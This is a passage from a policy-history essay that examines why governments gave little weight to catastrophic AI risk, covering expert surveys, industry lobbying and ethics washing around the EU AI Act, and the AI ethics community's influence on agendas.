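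The wording of the questions also greatly affects the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer gave a 50% chance within 45 years. They asked others when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the figure was 122 years. The two figures should be close, since an occupation consists of tasks. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking people for the probability of extinction itself promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat. He may be right, but it is hard to see how else to find out what probability researchers assign to it.

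Michael and colleagues also asked their respondents to guess what their peers believed. On one question, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. If specialists can misjudge their own field this badly, officials should not put much weight on a scientist's impression of what "most" colleagues think.

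The field was still divided in 2025. AAAI surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its panel on the future of AI research, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Like the earlier polls, this one predates the systems of 2026. The dates of the early surveys matter most for judging governments. In 2016 officials had only Müller and Bostrom's survey and Etzioni's. The 2040 date in the White House report matches Müller and Bostrom's survey, but the same passage omits what respondents had said about harm. The findings of Grace and colleagues were public from 2017.

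### How a divided field came to look united

The apparent consensus arose without anyone suppressing anything. Grosz and Stone, who chaired the Stanford project's standing committee and its panel, said openly that the panel "deliberately did not give much weight" to positions it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, because it wanted a balanced and sober assessment by people at the heart of the field. This approach is sensible for writing about self-driving cars, but when the question is whether the pessimists are right, it assumes that they are wrong. JASON then treated the panel's chosen moderation as evidence of what researchers thought.

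The choice of topic shaped the panel's report as much as the choice of members did. When Horvitz founded the project, he listed loss of control of AI systems among the topics it should study. The standing committee, which included him, then chose cities in 2030 as the topic of the first report. This gave the panel little reason to study loss of control, yet the Pentagon's advisers quoted its one sentence on the threat to humankind.

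The advisers also overlapped. Horvitz had been president of AAAI. Dietterich, its president in 2016, briefed JASON. AAAI's office distributed Etzioni's survey, and AAAI wrote to the White House in its own name. Etzioni sat on the Stanford panel, and Grosz and Stone believed the panel's report had influenced the White House. In November 2016 Etzioni took comfort from the White House report, which he thought had calmed public fears to some extent. An official reading all this would have seen four or five bodies agreeing, though they were to a large extent the same circle of people.

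They also heard from dissenters. Russell gave JASON the last briefing on its schedule. Bostrom's institute and Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI both wrote to the White House about the long-term problem of making AI systems share human values, and Goodfellow suggested public funding to address it early. Officials therefore had to decide which scientists to believe. The sceptics held most of the senior posts in the field's institutions. It must also have helped that their advice required governments to change very little, though no document shows an official reasoning this way.

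It is just as easy to select experts who take the danger seriously. In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander published *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list of distinguished researchers who did, including the AAAI fellow David McAllester. When Hinton and other leading figures signed a statement on extinction risk in May 2023, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, responded that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat. Fisher and Severini rightly complain that he glossed over deep divisions among experts, as JASON had done in favour of the sceptics.

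### Which experts to ask

In March 2018 the European Parliament's committee on science and technology options published *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, a collection of chapters by four people who disagreed. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, set out the case that AI could be an existential risk. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for urgent legislation. Miles Brundage of Oxford argued that the future could be very good if AI did not end in disaster. The computer scientist Peter Bentley wrote the sceptical chapter and called superintelligence a myth.

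Someone who counted the experts on each side here would have reached the opposite conclusion from someone who read JASON. But Bentley claimed his view should count for more, because computer scientists and engineers who build AI are "the people who understand AI the most". Häggström (2018), in *A spectacularly uneven AI report*, replied that nobody thinks farmers are specially qualified to predict the future of agriculture. Häggström is hardly neutral, as he wrote one of the rival chapters and called Bentley's "abysmally bad", but some of his objections are sound. Bentley had argued that progress must be slow because engineers must test an intelligent machine on every likely combination of inputs, which means 10^100 tests for 100 inputs of ten values each. Häggström answered that no engineer tests anything that way, including the people who make Microsoft Word.

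Fisher and Severini offer a more careful version of the point about farmers. They argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society rest on three questions that technical knowledge does not settle:

- Can anything non-biological be intelligent, and would people recognise it?
- How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Does innovation speed up, hold steady or run into bottlenecks?

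An engineer's answers to these questions draw on beliefs about history and philosophy, where engineers have no special authority. They would like governments to consult historians, philosophers and political theorists as well.

This weakens the case for deferring to the sceptics of 2016, and equally for deferring to the scientists who raised the alarm in 2023. Fisher and Severini put the heavier burden of proof on those who expect a transformation, who they say must argue that technology will keep progressing exponentially. That seems too demanding, since chess programs overtook people through steady gains alone. The burden may be fair for someone who claims that AGI is inevitable, but a government deciding whether to take precautions needs only a chance worth worrying about. Russell granted in a talk that few AI researchers thought superintelligence was imminent, but argued that a non-negligible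 possibility of it in the medium term was reason enough to start work.

Brooks and Etzioni were well placed to say what the systems of 2016 could do, and officials were right to listen. But "no cause for concern" is both a forecast and a judgement about how much risk is tolerable. When a government licenses a nuclear reactor, engineers estimate the chance of an accident and the regulator decides whether it is low enough. The Stanford panel and JASON gave officials a conclusion about the risk without estimating its probability. The surveys did contain estimates, but nobody in government seems to have asked whether a 5% chance of extinction was acceptable.

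## Industry lobbying and voluntary ethics principles

Many of the experts who advised governments on AI worked for companies that sold it. Eric Horvitz, who founded the Stanford project, ran a Microsoft laboratory. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired NSCAI, whose 15 members included people from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Schyns recounts this in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. Perhaps governments treated AI as a matter of competitiveness and ethics because the industry wanted them to.

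Critics call the industry's main technique ethics washing, which means promoting voluntary ethical principles in order to delay or avoid binding law. In their account it works like this:

1. Companies pay for research on AI ethics, which influences the questions academics study.
2. Company staff, and academics with company funding, sit on the committees that advise governments.
3. Companies publish principles and offer to police themselves.
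4. Ministers see all this activity and conclude that a law is unnecessary, or can at least wait.

A company can influence AI ethics research without anyone lying or taking a bribe. It can fund academics who already sincerely believe, for example, that better data will fix a biased program.

### An insider's account

*The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019) recounts Rodrigo Ochigame's 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. From 2017 Ito financed projects through a $27 million fund for AI ethics and governance. Most of the money came from two technology investors, one of them a Microsoft board member, and the fund's first director had previously led Google's public policy work on AI. Facebook gave $7.5 million for an AI ethics centre in Munich in January 2019. Two months later Amazon and the US National Science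 Foundation launched a $20 million programme on fairness in AI.

Ochigame distinguished three ways a government can handle a technology: leave companies to follow voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that barely affect profits, or restrict or ban the technology. Companies tend to support the first two and oppose the third. When San Francisco and several other cities banned facial recognition, for example, Microsoft lobbied elsewhere for milder laws that would require tests for bias.

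Most of Ochigame's first-hand evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, a group that Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In 2018 California was considering a bill to replace cash bail with software that scores how risky a defendant is. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such software altogether, but the Partnership drafted a statement on how to use it responsibly. Ito complained privately to a financier that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but he kept the Media Lab in the group.

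This is good evidence that the Partnership, an industry body, turned a question about whether to use bail software into one about how to use it. It is weaker evidence that companies were protecting their profits, because none of the big firms in the Partnership sold bail software, as The Intercept article acknowledges. Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of both DeepMind and the Partnership, agreed in a private meeting that promoting AI ethics had become "whitewashing", but said they had started with nobler intentions.

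Ochigame wrote about jails, policing and drones, not loss of control, but the argument extends to catastrophic risk, whose obvious remedies include licensing the most powerful systems or not building them. If companies steer governments towards problems that companies can fix cheaply, one would expect governments to leave both superintelligence and bans on facial recognition off their agendas. Such steering would also help explain why fairness and privacy were so common in the guidelines that Hagendorff counted.

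### Governments that wanted a soft option

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), Ben Wagner, a professor in Vienna, called ethics "the new 'industry self-regulation'", but thought that it also suited governments that were unable or unwilling to regulate. His industry example was a member of DeepMind's ethics team who repeatedly told a conference how ethical the company was, and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. His government example was the European Commission, which planned to base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why it didn't enforce the Charter instead, since people can go to court over a right but not over a guideline.

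The Commission had hinted at stricter rules without saying what would trigger them. Wagner thought companies would probably have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before the Commission acted. He proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethics scheme seriously, including independent oversight and a clear statement of what happens when the scheme conflicts with the law.

If Wagner is right, lobbying was only part of the cause. A government that hopes to lead the world in AI has its own reasons to prefer guidelines to laws, and governments had linked technology to economic growth and national standing for decades before Google was founded.

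### Who pays the ethicists

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) was an attempt to measure how much academics depend on technology companies. It covered computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015. Of the 33 whose funding could be established, 19 (58%) had received grants or awards directly from large technology companies. If student funding and past jobs are also counted, 32 (97%) had some financial tie.

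These figures give no sign that companies targeted ethicists. By the same method, 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding (58%) had received company money directly, the same share as among ethicists. The wider measure was also high for computer scientists in general, at 84%. The percentages leave out professors whose funding was unknown, who made up about a third of the ethics group.

Abdalla and Abdalla argued that money distorts research whatever the donor intends, because academics learn which questions attract grants. They did not claim that technology companies set out to manipulate anyone. They compared the companies with tobacco firms, which funded scientists through a research council that avoided studying the harm from smoking, and noted that the tobacco firms' motives came out only through litigation. There has been no comparable litigation over AI ethics funding.

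They also found that 10 of 17 position papers in *Nature* and *Science* on AI's effects on society had at least one author with a company tie. But they found these papers by searching for words such as "fairness", "bias" and "racist", so their sample can't show whether company money discouraged work on catastrophic risk.

The dates also fit the theory poorly. The White House set AGI aside in October 2016, before Ito's fund began in 2017 and before Microsoft and Google published their principles in 2018. Ethics funding might help explain what European governments did later, but it came too late to explain the White House's decision, which was the most explicit of the period.

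### Lobbying over general-purpose AI

There is much better evidence of lobbying over the EU's AI Act, because campaigners and journalists obtained many of the documents through freedom of information requests. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. For instance, a program that screened job applicants would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. This left open how to regulate general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which people could use for either task.

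In 2022 the French government, which then chaired the Council of the EU, proposed some duties for developers of general-purpose AI systems. Google told the European Commission that its general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves, and that some of the rules would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". In September the US government told the Council's Czech presidency in an unofficial paper that similar duties were "technically difficult, and in some cases impossible".

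OpenAI lobbied too. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published a seven-page paper that the company had sent to officials in September 2022. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote. Several changes followed that the companies had asked for:

| Company | Request | What lawmakers did |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Microsoft, 2022 | Do not put high-risk duties on developers of general-purpose AI | The Council postponed the detailed rules by at least 18 months |
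| OpenAI, September 2022 | Drop an amendment making AI high-risk if its output could pass for a person's | Parliament left it out of the text it approved in June 2023 |
| OpenAI, September 2022 | Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions | Lawmakers added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Let companies assess for themselves whether a system is high-risk | Negotiators accepted a form of self-assessment in principle that October |

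Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for." OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's aim of safe AI.

The companies had better access than their critics. Members of the European Parliament recorded 1,012 meetings about AI by mid-January 2023, and Schyns counted 56% of them as meetings with companies or trade associations. Google had the most, with 28. The imbalance was greater at the Commission, where senior officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The technology sector's annual EU lobbying budget had risen from €97 million to €113 million in two years. Meta sent member states a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles.

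Nearly half of the 52 members of the Commission's advisory group, the HLEG, came from business, and nine of its academics and civil society representatives had funding ties to large technology companies. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and HLEG member, accused the industry of ethics washing in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019).

The effect of this lobbying is hard to judge. Meetings are a poor measure of influence, and most members of the Parliament did not have to report theirs. The consumer group BEUC had 18 of the recorded meetings, more than Microsoft. France had turned against strict rules by 2023, partly because it hoped the French start-up Mistral would build a European rival to ChatGPT. Besides making deletions, Parliament added duties for developers of large models, including risk assessments, in its June 2023 text.

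The original gap came from the Commission, and the companies' lobbyists were defending a principle it had already chosen. According to Council minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission had seen no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated".

Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". This is reasonable if the danger is an unfair hiring decision, because the employer knows how it is using the program. But if a model might help someone make a weapon, or escape its developer's control, the danger exists before any customer has chosen a use for it, and a law that regulates only uses would apply to the developer too late. Companies trying to avoid paperwork could therefore have weakened protection against catastrophe without ever discussing catastrophe.

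### What industry said about rogue AI

Business groups addressed catastrophic risk directly in a few cases. Such cases are needed to show that companies lobbied against the topic itself, because lobbying against regulation in general does not show this.

The clearest example of industry dismissing catastrophic risk comes from the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, which answered the White House's request for comments in 2016. In the part of its submission that MIRI reproduced, the Chamber wrote that fears of "rogue AI" "fundamentally misunderstand what Artificial Intelligence is" and assume that machines could become sentient. It accepted that people might misuse AI, through error or malice, and wanted scrutiny of such misuse. Its argument about sentience was weak, because a machine can pursue a badly chosen goal without being conscious.

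Think tanks went further. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy group in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to the "scientists and luminaries" who had warned that AI could doom humanity, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. ITIF argued that panic about AI could discourage investment. An analyst at its Center for Data Innovation told FedScoop that the most important thing the government could do was destigmatise AI and pursue it aggressively.

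Some in industry wanted to keep catastrophic risk off the agenda, but others, including OpenAI, raised it themselves. Manuel Beltran of Boeing told the White House that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". X, Google's research laboratory for ambitious projects, endorsed the research topics in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, though as a way to make better products. ITIF mocked one of the best-known technology executives in the world for spreading alarm.

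The White House seems to have heard both sides. It acknowledged that "influential industry leaders" had drawn attention to fears about superintelligence, and that in the worst case humans might go extinct. It gave those fears little weight in policy but did not adopt the Chamber's view that they were simply a misunderstanding.

### Existential risk as a lobbying tool

Some critics make the opposite accusation, that the industry promotes talk of existential risk for its own benefit. Kayser-Bril's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) argues that AI executives talk about extinction because it distracts from the harm their products do now. Unlike tobacco companies, which cast doubt on the evidence that smoking was dangerous, AI companies, he says, tell everyone that their product might end civilisation and that only they can control it. Corporate Europe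 Observatory made a similar accusation in 2023, calling the focus on existential risk "useful to Big Tech" for gaining political access and making voluntary promises about the distant future.

Kayser-Bril, of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, bases his argument mostly on timing. In March 2023 executives including Musk signed a call for a pause on new language models, and by his account none of them paused. The EU was then negotiating the AI Act, which dealt with discrimination and other present harms. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that companies had adopted in the United States.

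He is right that the executives' behaviour was hard to reconcile with their words, but he infers their motive without a document that shows it. He also writes that US government documents from 2016 never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks, but the White House had mentioned extinction that October. Musk had been warning about AI since at least 2015, six years before the Commission proposed the Act, so he can't have started in order to weaken it, though he might have found the warnings convenient later.

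In the lobbying papers that Corporate Europe Observatory and Schyns quote, companies argue from cost, feasibility, innovation and competition with China, but not from extinction risk. This also counts against the idea that extinction was the industry's best argument against the AI Act.

### Whether one theory can explain both

In 2019 Ochigame thought companies were promoting work on bias to avoid regulation, while by 2026 Kayser-Bril thought they were promoting fears of extinction to distract people from bias. Both could be right if companies have always wanted to avoid binding rules on their current products and have changed their message as the threat of regulation changed. Voluntary fairness principles were useful to them in 2018, when Europe had no draft AI law. Once it had one, drawing attention to a more distant danger might have been more useful.

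The best documentary evidence for this combined theory is a Microsoft position paper from October 2023. Microsoft argued that the Act should cover "only the most capable category of models", which would have excluded other foundation models. As Ochigame pointed out, large companies may also welcome some regulation because they can afford compliance staff and smaller rivals can't. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for a licensing agency.

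Google wanted negotiators to reject a special tier for the most capable models, which would have subjected them to regular outside vetting and audits. Meta also objected to rules for advanced AI, calling the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose models "regulatory overreach" in early 2025, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. If alarm about advanced AI was meant to deflect regulation, it worked poorly, because it helped prompt proposals for rules aimed at the largest developers.

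A theory is also hard to test if it says companies are protecting their products both when they ignore catastrophe and when they warn about it, since either behaviour would support it. Internal memos could settle the matter, as they did for tobacco, but neither Ochigame nor Kayser-Bril presents one about keeping superintelligence off the agenda or putting it on.

Even if the theory is true, it mainly explains why companies preferred voluntary commitments, not why those commitments were about fairness. A company could have promoted voluntary principles on superintelligence just as easily in 2018, and OpenAI did roughly that with its Charter. Lobbying in Brussels and Washington also can't easily explain the Chinese and African strategies, which had much the same priorities.

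### The danger of dismissing ethics

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) accepts that ethics washing is real and growing, but warns that its critics have begun to treat ethics itself as a public relations exercise, which she calls "ethics bashing". She says they confuse moral philosophy with the ethics boards and codes that companies set up in its name, see it as an alternative to political action, or dismiss it as detached academic talk.

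Bietti sees ethics as a way of inquiring into what people should do, one that doesn't favour self-regulation over law. Ochigame's case against bail software illustrates her point. The argument that a court should not jail someone because of a score, even a statistically fair one, is a moral argument that supports a ban.

People can make the same mistake about catastrophic risk. If executives gain from talking about extinction, officials have good reason to check their claims and treat their policy proposals with caution. But that gain is very weak evidence about whether an advanced AI system could escape human control, just as the Chamber of Commerce's interest in selling AI did not make "rogue AI" any more likely.

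## The AI ethics community's influence on the agenda

The AI ethics community consists of researchers and campaigners concerned mainly with bias, privacy, accountability and other present harms of AI. Technology companies paid for a good deal of AI ethics research, but the complaints came from researchers and campaigners who had found these harms in software that companies and public agencies were already using. They urged governments to deal with these harms first. That may have left little influence over the agenda to the AI risk community, the researchers, funders and advocates concerned mainly with catastrophic risk from future AI.

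### The case for starting with present harms

In May 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, analysed a program that some judges used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. In one Florida county, the program had rated 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, against 23% of the white ones. The program's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either race. Researchers soon proved that both claims could be true. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot mean the same chance of reoffending in both groups and also produce the same rates of false alarms and misses in both.

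A model can be biased even when its data is labelled correctly and nobody means any harm. The National Science and Technology Council illustrated this with an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a company trains a model to spot false names. Invented names are often unique, so the model learns to flag any first name that appears only once in its data. A small ethnic minority with its own first names will have more of these one-off names, so the model will wrongly flag more of its members.

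Governments had good reasons to act on harms such as discrimination by AI systems. Researchers could measure these harms. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial facial-analysis programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time, and of lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time. The victims were identifiable people who could complain. Much of the harm was already illegal, since an employer who rejects applicants for being women breaks the law whether a manager or a program makes the decision. Officials could enforce that law without settling questions about the future of AI.

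The AI ethics community called for stronger measures than most governments took. The first recommendation in the *AI Now 2017 Report*, from the AI Now Institute at New York University, was that agencies responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education should stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders can't examine.

All this shows that governments were right to act on bias, but not that they should have ignored catastrophic risk, because a government can regulate hiring software and also pay a few people to study loss of control. Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who co-founded AI Now, made the stronger claim in her June 2016 New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, which called the hand-wringing over superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She wrote that the affluent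 white men who dominated the debate might well see a superintelligent predator as the biggest risk, but "for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here".

Crawford had a point about who worked in AI. The White House reported in October 2016 that women made up 13.7% of participants at one of the largest AI conferences of 2015. This helps explain why some people worry about superintelligence and others don't, but it doesn't show which of them is right. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) replies that such arguments may be valid but miss Bostrom's main worry. Like Russell, he thought a danger could deserve attention without being likely.

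### How these priorities reached governments

Crawford had direct access to the officials who were preparing American AI policy. She spoke at the first White House workshop, in Seattle in May 2016. On 7 July she and Meredith Whittaker, who had founded Google's Open Research group, chaired the last workshop, called AI Now, in New York. According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts met in a closed workshop during the day, and the public joined them in the evening. The White House science office and National Economic Council were partners in the event, and research groups at Google and Microsoft supported it.

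The organisers had set the event's time horizon in advance. Its title ended with "in the Near-Term", and Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) said in May that it would cover the next five to ten years, so fears of an AI catastrophe in 2040 would have been off topic. Crawford asked the audience who would benefit from AI systems and "who gets to decide how these systems work", according to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016).

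The earlier workshops had a similar emphasis. Conn (2016) reported in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, written for the Future of Life Institute, that many speakers in Seattle put short-term concerns ahead of AGI. Oren Etzioni opened by arguing that there was plenty of time to deal with AGI later. At the second workshop, in Washington, two White House officials described their difficulties with inadvertently biased programs in work on crime and policing. Conn thought many of the same problems would need solving before AGI, and did not treat this emphasis as a defeat.

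Fairness was a theme at three of the five workshops. But AI Now's founders seem to have strengthened a concern that the White House had already raised in reports on big data in May 2014 and May 2016. The White House also devoted the Pittsburgh workshop to safety and control. The speakers there included Dario Amodei, first author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

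In October, the week the White House report came out, Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Calo was a law professor whose laboratory at the University of Washington had co-hosted the Seattle workshop, and he and Crawford had both helped to organise the series. Their article came too late to affect the report, but the two had spent months working with the officials responsible for it. A year later, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Calo's guide to the subject, put justice and equity first among the key questions.

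International bodies then took up the same concerns. Forty-two countries adopted the OECD's AI principles in May 2019, and the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them a month later. In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that opposed using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The United States was not a member at the time.

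The community's influence in Washington was clearest in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights of October 2022. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist known for her work on race and genetics, led the project at the White House science office. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler, computer scientists who worked on it with her, had helped develop an early method for detecting and removing discrimination by algorithms. Rashida Richardson, previously AI Now's director of policy research, advised the same office, and none of the four had come from research on catastrophic risk.

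Nelson's team set out five protections in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to automated systems. The Blueprint was not binding, but under the first protection it asked developers to test systems before release and to be prepared not to release them. The AI risk community would ask the same of anyone building a dangerous model.

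Governments adopted the community's vocabulary more readily than its demands. Binding rules tended to follow particular scandals. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) credits high-profile incidents with driving several policy shifts, including the pushback against discriminatory software in Britain's visa system and a California law requiring bots to identify themselves. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) says that critical research on AI also informed the EU AI Act's focus on present harms. This is plausible, but the paper compares three manifestos and does not trace how the research reached lawmakers.

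### Whether ethics crowded out catastrophic risk

The claim that this success crowded out catastrophic risk could mean that the two concerns competed for limited attention, that the ethics community opposed the people worried about catastrophic risk, or that hardly any of those people were involved in the debate.

AI ethics and catastrophic risk can compete for policymakers' attention without any hostility between their advocates. A minister may have a few hours a month for AI, and time spent on hiring software leaves less for superintelligence. In an article carried by The Wire Science, Calo applied the same reasoning in reverse, arguing that money and attention are finite and that talk of extinction diverts them from the harm AI already does.

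Three cases suggest that competition from the ethics community was not the main reason governments paid little attention to catastrophic risk. If it had been, catastrophic risk should have received more attention where that community was weak. President Trump's first administration gave algorithmic discrimination a lower priority than President Obama's had, but it did not turn to loss of control instead. Chinese planners did not take their priorities from ethics groups such as AI Now either. Britain had an active ethics community and a government centre for data ethics, yet its government wrote in 2021 that it took the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. This evidence is limited, since there are only three cases and they differed in other ways.

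There is some evidence of active opposition to the focus on superintelligence. Crawford and Calo argued in print that people should worry about other problems, and Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, academics on the EU's HLEG, also criticized this focus. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, an arts and humanities scholar complained that Bostrom's and Tegmark's "wonderful stories" made AGI easy to talk about, but said this did not make it the greatest risk.

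However, calling catastrophic risk a distraction is not the same as removing it from a government document. Much of the fiercest criticism also dates from 2023, when catastrophic risk was already on the agenda. That year the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *Big bang, low bar* sets out to answer them.

The American evidence best fits the view that catastrophic risk was neglected because few people concerned about it took part in policy discussions. Baum (2016), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, attributed slow progress on AI policy to weak links between government and AI developers. He noted that computer science had less of a tradition of policy work than biotechnology or nuclear engineering. The ethics community could partly make up for this because it included lawyers and could work with civil rights groups that had lobbied for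 decades. The AI risk community had more philosophers and mathematicians. It did take some part, since MIRI and Bostrom's institute wrote to the White House and Amodei spoke in Pittsburgh. But if thin representation was the problem, catastrophic risk would have been neglected even without the ethics community's work on biased software.

### What the experiments tested

The best experimental evidence on distraction comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated what AI was capable of causing,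 how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Only the third experiment asked every participant about all three.

The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed ratings compared with the control group. "Significant" means statistically significant after correction for the many hypotheses tested.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
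|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28, significant | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

The only result that looks like distraction is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harm, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong (a forum popular in the AI risk community), took the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

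That is a fair reading for public opinion, but the experiments provide little evidence about governments before 2023. They tested whether talk of extinction reduces concern about bias, while the crowding-out claim is that talk of bias reduced concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi did show some people headlines about immediate harms, so their public data could help with this question, but their article discusses only the effects of the existential headlines. They also surveyed the public, who can rate every danger as serious, rather than officials, who have to decide which dangers get staff and money.

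Talk of present harms may even have helped build an audience for AI risks in general. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, report that public concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. They found that campaigns centred on extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation.

### Attempts at common ground

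Some researchers, including Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, thought the quarrel was unnecessary. When they were writing their paper, Stix was coordinating the HLEG and Maas worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. They feared that if the two communities treated attention as zero-sum, officials would see them as rival interest groups and listen to neither. They cited nanotechnology, where a public feud in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature. As a counterexample, they cited a group of scientists who agreed to oppose anti-missile defences and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them.

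Stix and Maas proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law. People who can't settle a deep disagreement but face an urgent practical problem agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, one person may want AI researchers to be careful about publishing because criminals could misuse their work, and another because open publication could become disastrous as systems grow more powerful. Both can support the same publication rules. Stix and Maas saw opportunities for similar agreement on military AI, disinformation, and protection from manipulation and surveillance.

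They acknowledged that such an agreement might break down as AI changed, or cut short a debate that would have produced a better policy. The worst result would be agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. Governments had already published many such phrases.

The proposal does not seem to have produced a lasting coalition. When an open letter called for a pause on large AI experiments in March 2023, Gebru and three other prominent critics of language models replied that it ignored the harm companies were already doing. Cooperation is clearest on autonomous weapons, where Stix and Maas said it was already under way. The Future of Life Institute was still campaigning on the issue in September 2026, when it co-sponsored a forum with the Red Cross and six governments where ministers called for talks on a binding treaty.

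Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* proposes a compromise closer to the ethics community's position. It argues that work on pressing, tangible problems will also reduce existential risk, so extinction need not be a priority. The White House had made a similar argument in 2016. The argument is stronger for problems such as opaque models than for problems such as biased hiring tools.

### The ethics community's current position

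The AI Now Institute has become more hostile to talk of AGI as governments have taken it up. In 2025 it called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because the promised benefits of AGI could excuse almost any harm or expense, and the prospect of it gave governments a reason to put off dealing with current systems. The institute also argued that warnings of existential risk make AI look all-powerful, which attracts investment and feeds the idea of an arms race with China. It describes current models as shallow, which is hard to defend now that they prove theorems. But its political argument doesn't depend on that description, since a government waiting for AGI can neglect welfare claimants whether or not AGI arrives.

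AlgorithmWatch's position is softer. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that the group takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. Their main target is longtermism, which they define as the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. They argue that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people gives a harm so large that no violation of anyone's rights today can compare. They consider genuine dialogue impossible as long as the other side reasons this way.

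This is a good objection to one argument for giving catastrophe priority, but many people who fear catastrophe don't need that argument. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Loi and colleagues also describe a path to catastrophe that begins with their own subject, in which human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and countries that can't cooperate can't deal with an existential threat. They think longtermists neglect this path because it is harder to model than a misaligned machine.

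## Ministerial remits and the ownership of risk

Concerns raised by scientists, companies and campaigners got into a national strategy only if some part of government took them up. A remit is the set of subjects that a ministry, agency or commission is formally responsible for. Catastrophic risk from AI may have been left out because it was in nobody's remit, not because anyone in government had decided it was unimportant.

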